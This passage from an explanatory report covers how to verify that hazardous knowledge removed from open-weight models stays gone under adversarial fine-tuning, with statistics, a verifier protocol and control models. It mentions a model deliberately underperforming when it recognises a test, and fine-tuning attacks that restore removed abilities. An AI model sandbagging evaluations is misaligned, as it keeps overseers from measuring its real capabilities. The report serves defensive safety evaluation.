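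OpenAI wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would make the world noticeably more dangerous, so it compared the model with existing ones. That test becomes easier to pass as existing models improve, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could add up to a high absolute risk. To find out whether the filtering had worked, they would have needed to compare gpt-oss with an unfiltered version of it. The closest model they had was o4-mini, a different OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology data, and it did no better on biology than its general ability would predict.

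Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai co-wrote, describes vetted security partners evaluating the model before the company published the weights. It also calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for any open release. Such a delay is most useful if the partners are allowed to fine-tune the model, because prompts alone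 missed so much in the experiments with Llama.

### What 300 failed attempts establish

Suppose a verifier makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The verifier can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this probability equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, so the success rate is probably below 1%. A convenient approximation is 3/n.

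This limit, like the one on leaked answers, applies only to attempts of the same kind, such as answers to one prompt or fine-tuning runs with the same data and learning rate.

Verifiers can also easily overcount their attempts to restore the ability. Fine-tuning a model once and then asking it 300 questions is one attempt, because all 300 answers depend on the same training run. If that run failed through bad luck, every answer will look reassuring. O'Brien and colleagues used 34 processor-hours to attack one of their 6.9-billion-weight models. At that rate, 300 separate runs would take 10,200 processor-hours, about two thirds of what they needed to train the model.

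A model may also deliberately underperform if it recognises that it is being tested, and the framework notes that leading models increasingly can.

### A protocol for a verifier

No standard procedure exists for testing whether fine-tuning restores a removed ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that judging the worst case for an open-weight model requires malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate it rigorously. The experiments so far suggest what a reasonable test would contain, though the numbers below are only illustrative.

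The verifier and the provider first agree on the attacker's budget. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. It warns that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The budget should therefore match the strongest attacker who might share the result, even if most users could not carry out the attack themselves. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure attacks in steps, tokens, computing power or effort, so the agreement has to fix all of these. Suppose it allows 34 processor-hours per run, 300 million tokens of text and 50 runs.

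Next, the verifier collects 2,000 facts about the subject that can't be inferred from one another. The attack trains the model on 800 of them, the verifier uses 200 to pick the most successful run, and the remaining 1,000 give the final score. The final score needs separate questions because the best of 50 runs will look good partly by luck on the questions used to pick it. The provider must not see any of the questions beforehand, or it could train the model to fail on them. The 2,000 questions would cost around $100,000 at WMDP's price per question.

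The 50 runs cover five learning rates, two kinds of training text (research papers and questions with answers) and five random seeds. Both kinds of text are necessary because the models that O'Brien and colleagues filtered resisted long training on papers but not training on benchmark questions. The papers must not state the held-out facts. The verifier should also know which edit the provider used, since an informed attacker can undo a defence such as SpecDef. Before testing the provider's model, the verifier should try the attack on a model that is known to contain hidden facts. If the attack can't recover those facts, its failure on the provider's model is little evidence that the knowledge was removed.

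The verifier then runs the same attacks on a control, a model of the same size and design trained without the subject. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Model | Before the attack | After the most successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 66% |
| Edited | 27% | 47% |
| Filtered control | 26% | 30% |

Before the attack, the edited model scores almost as low as the control. Afterwards it scores 17 points above the control, nearly half of the original model's 36-point lead, so the edit left about half of the knowledge recoverable. Without the control, the provider could present the drop from 66% to 47% as a success.

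A pass rule could require the edited model's lead over the control to be below five points, with 95% confidence. If E and C are the two scores after the attack, as fractions, and n is the number of test questions, the rule is

(E − C) + 1.645 × √((E(1 − E) + C(1 − C))/n) < 0.05

An edited model scoring 31% would pass, because its lead of 1 point plus a margin of 3.4 comes to 4.4. With only 500 questions, the margin would be 4.8 and the same model would fail. With the 29 biology questions that Xiao and colleagues used, the margin would be about 20 points, and no honestly obtained result could pass. The margin allows for luck in the choice of questions, but not in the 50 runs, and it doesn't account for untried attacks.

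The rule should also set a maximum score for the edited model. Otherwise, if the attack raised both models to 60%, the edited one would pass even though it would still be easy to make dangerous. The verifier should also test general knowledge, because a badly damaged model can pass. Some ordinary text should be mixed into the attack in case an attacker could use it to repair that damage.

A control also lets the verifier test skills, which held-out facts can't do. The verifier can compare how much training the edited model and the control each need to reach the same level. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the control would be the model trained without biology articles. If the rule were that an edited model must need at least 90% as many tokens as the control to catch up, the RMU model would have failed and the gradient-routing model would have passed.

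### Who supplies the control

Usually only the provider can supply the control, because only the provider has the training data and the recipe. A dishonest provider can easily cheat by secretly training the control on some of the hazardous documents. The control will then recover the hazardous ability well under attack, and the edited model will look good by comparison. The verifier therefore needs evidence of how the provider trained the control, such as the records and proofs of procedure, as well as tests of the control itself.

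Even a control model built honestly may retain hazardous knowledge. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests of open biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous pathogens out of the training data. Harmful knowledge could persist in the models' hidden layers, and common techniques could recover it. Using such a model as the control would set the standard for removal too low.

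A full-size control has the same drawback as a retrained reference, since a provider who has paid for one might as well release it. A cheaper option is to train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, apply the edit to the unfiltered one, and run the protocol on the pair. A regulator or an independent laboratory could do this without the provider's data. O'Brien and colleagues have already trained such a pair, and a verifier could use similar models to learn which attacks work before testing the full-size model. But passing the protocol at the smaller size shows only that the edit works on small models.
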